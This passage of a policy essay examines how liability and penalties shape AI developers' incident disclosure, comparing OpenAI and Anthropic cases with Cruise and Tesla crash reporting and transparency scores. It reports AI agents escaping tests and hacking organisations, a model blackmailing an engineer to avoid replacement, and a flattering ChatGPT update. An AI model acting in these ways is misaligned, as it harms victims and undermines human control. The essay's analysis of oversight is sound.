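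The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one, and suggests that it may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) seems to contradict this. The article, which is about the wiki, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but the spokesperson may have meant the Hugging Face report.

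A narrow reading is defensible. Agents that were allowed to read the wiki's pages posted about 18,000 messages there, which is a nuisance but hard to call serious harm to property. The RubyGems incident comes closer to qualifying. In Lawfare, Maarten Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If so, OpenAI may have broken no rule by staying silent about the smaller incidents.

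These four cases can't show whether penalties made OpenAI more or less open. They differ in severity, in the victim's ability to trace the attack and in what the law required, and all four come from one company. They are also a biased sample, because an incident that a developer kept hidden would not be on the list.

### What disclosure cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the most legal trouble over incidents they announced themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over these attacks and the Hugging Face breach, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested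 information and is assessing the replies.

The developers would not necessarily have done better to say nothing. The Hugging Face incident seems to be OpenAI's most serious known incident, so it would probably have attracted regulators whoever revealed it. The Commission is also said to be interested in whether the companies assessed their risks properly, which is a question about care. And a lack of detail made things worse. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

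The companies may not owe anything, because the AI Act exempts research and the attacks happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies win this argument, developers will have little reason to fear a European fine for hiding a future escape from a test.

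OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI calls the case without merit. The claimants want a court order that would prevent further attacks. Such an order could constrain the company more than a modest fine.

In Australia, OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious that the company had taken months to tell them. According to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026), an OpenAI executive conceded to lawmakers on October 6 that the company had botched its handling of the incident. The affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI therefore faced consequences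 for disclosing one incident and for being slow to disclose another, in both cases before any regulator had fined it.

### Whether they disclosed more afterwards

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic announced a fourth attack by one of its models. A week later, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months. It also published a voluntary procedure for investigating and publishing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for staff to report safety problems internally.

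OpenAI also revealed more about Australia after the political reaction. By the end of September it had apologised, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission's new powers took effect on August 2, but they don't deserve all the credit for these disclosures. Researchers published the wiki findings on September 4 and the RubyGems findings a week later. Early in September, the Commission also warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to clear up old problems first. Any of these could have produced the same burst of disclosure. The researchers' work probably mattered a good deal because it showed that outsiders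 could identify incidents OpenAI had not announced, which corresponds to a higher detection probability in the models.

The Commission's decision on whether to fine anyone will be a better test. If it fines OpenAI over Hugging Face but does nothing about RubyGems, other developers will learn to keep quiet about incidents they would otherwise have reported.

### Compulsory crash reports

Driverless cars offer a longer record, because American companies have had to report certain crashes since June 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can fine a company for each day a report is overdue.

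In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings, its staff tried to show officials the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

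| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred, November 2024 |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. Cruise stopped operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

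Fear of a penalty may not explain what Cruise left out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to officials, and found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that Cruise had caused the original collision. The firm was investigating its own client, but its report was unflattering and Cruise published it. On this account, Cruise was mainly protecting its reputation, and nobody considered what the regulators needed to know.

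In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened, when the rules generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. As with RubyGems, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is hiding incidents or failing to find them in its own data. A daily fine gives the company a reason to fix either problem.

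Companies under the same rules also differ in how much they let the public see. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the crash descriptions Tesla submits as confidential business information, while Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has let NHTSA publish the descriptions Waymo submits. Both companies face the same penalty for not reporting, so the penalty can't explain the difference. Waymo may be more open because it thinks its safety record compares well with human drivers'.

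### Scores for transparency

Incident reports are only a small part of what AI developers could publish. Since 2023, a team led by Stanford researchers has compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on whether they disclose things like their training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of their models. The table gives the scores of the six companies that appear in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions.

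| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom. The average score across all the companies scored rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 40. It fell partly because the 2025 index added tougher questions and new companies, so rankings within a year are more reliable than changes between years.

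The differences between companies are too large for liability law alone to explain. In 2025 IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, although all three are American companies that people can sue in the same courts. Their exposure to lawsuits does differ. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want documentation before they buy, and far fewer members of the public use its models than use OpenAI's.

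One finding, that developers were especially secretive about their training data, fits the fear of penalties better. American copyright law comes close to a per-output penalty for using that data unlawfully. A copyright owner can generally claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A developer that published a full list of the books it had used would give claimants most of the information they need to calculate what to claim.

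But developers were also secretive about how much computing power they used, which creates no copyright claim, so commercial rivalry explains that secrecy better than fear of lawsuits does. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI had an obvious motive not to mention lawsuits, so the statement doesn't rule them out as a reason, but it does show that a developer can have sufficient reason for secrecy without them.

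### Findings that embarrassed their authors

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time. The same month, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It admitted that some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off.

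OpenAI later described an unreleased model that behaved so badly that the company took it offline and built new safeguards. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi calls the report extremely candid. OpenAI kept it off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion, which is a strange reason for discretion about its own failures and one unrelated to lawsuits.

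Most of these findings would not lead to a per-output penalty. The engineer was fictional and the misaligned model was unreleased, so there were no outside victims to compensate. The flattering update did reach the public, but OpenAI described a general fault without counting the harmful answers. A heavy charge for each harm would probably strengthen this pattern, in which developers write freely about tests but say little about individual injuries.

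OpenAI's disclosure in October 2025 is harder to reconcile with that view. Two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company over their son's suicide, it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI probably would not have released the figure if it had let its lawyers suppress everything relevant to the lawsuit.

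But OpenAI chose what to count. It estimated how many users were in distress, not how many received a harmful reply. It also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Both disclosures were useful to the public, and OpenAI used them to present the problem as one it was dealing with. A court could not use either to count violations and calculate a fixed penalty for each.

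### Reasons for silence without a penalty

Safety can be a good reason to withhold details. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The company told the public about the danger but sent details of the unrepaired weaknesses only to people who could fix them. It had reason to withhold those details even without a penalty on disclosure, and most security experts would approve of its decision.

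The same reasoning can't excuse silence towards a victim. OpenAI could have told RubyGems in a short private message that its agents were responsible, without helping any attacker or giving away a trade secret. If OpenAI did know about the attack, fear of lawsuits or embarrassment explains its silence better than concern about attackers or trade secrets does.

Competition could discourage warnings even without legal penalties. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous ability in its model. Publishing a warning lets others prepare defences, but it also gives a rival some evidence that the laboratory has made progress, because more advanced models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. The rival may then speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory most because it has a bigger lead to lose.

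An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose a warning is worth $4 million to the laboratory because it helps prevent accidents. The cost of preparing a warning is spread evenly between zero and $20 million. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses $4 million and a less advanced one loses $2 million. Sixty percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. The rival gains from speeding up only if more than half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

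| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Always | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Half the time | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The first two rows aren't stable. If the rival never reacts, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so it would gain by reacting. If it always reacts, advanced laboratories stop warning, and the rival reacts only to laboratories that aren't ahead. The outcome settles at the third row, where the rival gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Competition has then halved the warnings from advanced laboratories without any legal penalty.

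In this example, if publishing a warning also exposed the laboratory to $1 million in expected liability, a warning would be worth $3 million instead of $4 million, and both kinds of laboratory would publish a quarter fewer warnings. An expected penalty of $2 million for silence would raise the number of warnings by half, but the rival would then speed up after three quarters of warnings instead of half of them. Ding finds the same result for a subsidy for reporting, and warns that a regulator who looked only at the number and quality of warnings would not notice that the race had sped up.

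In Ding's model, adding a confidential reporting channel can make each public warning much less likely to set off a race. This supports letting developers report some dangers to the AI Office or a similar body without telling competitors, although the public would learn less.

No data supports the model yet. Ding accepts that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement in April changed OpenAI's plans. The model also concerns dangerous abilities, and applies less well to ordinary harms such as wrong medicine doses, because disclosing those would give a rival no useful information. A warning may also attract customers as well as competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in saying so, dismissed Anthropic's announcement as "fear-based marketing". If he was partly right, competition encourages some warnings and discourages others.

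### Records as a defence

Records can protect the company that keeps them as well as endanger it. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Aidan Kierans and colleagues support thorough safety documentation, drawing on nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They point out that secrecy makes it difficult to check developers' safety claims or to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. A careful developer should want liability to be easy to decide, because its records can show that it took reasonable care.

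Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each face a $5 million negligence claim. Without records, a court finds the careful one liable 40% of the time and the careless one 60%. With full records, it finds the careful one liable 10% of the time and the careless one 95%. Keeping records therefore saves the careful developer $1.5 million on average and costs the careless one $1.75 million. If courts also became suspicious of companies without records, the careless developer would gain less by not keeping them.

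Both sides in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death have used figures from OpenAI's records of his conversations with ChatGPT. In their complaint, his parents say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and argue that the company could therefore have stepped in. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If OpenAI had monitored less, it would have had fewer warnings to explain, but without the conversations it would have lost part of its defence.

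This counter-argument is sound for a developer that tests well and fixes what it finds. It is weaker for one that tests well but launches with a fault it can't fix, because its records show both that it was careful and that it knew about the fault. The cybersecurity lawyers who discouraged written reports evidently thought the risk of proving a client's knowledge outweighed the benefit of proving its care, though they allowed more to be written about clients with good defences.

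The effect of a per-output penalty also depends on whether it requires negligence. Under a strict penalty, a company can't reduce what it owes by using its records to prove it was careful. The records can only help establish the number of harmful outputs. A legislator who wanted careful developers to keep good records would have to reduce the penalty for those who could show they had been careful.
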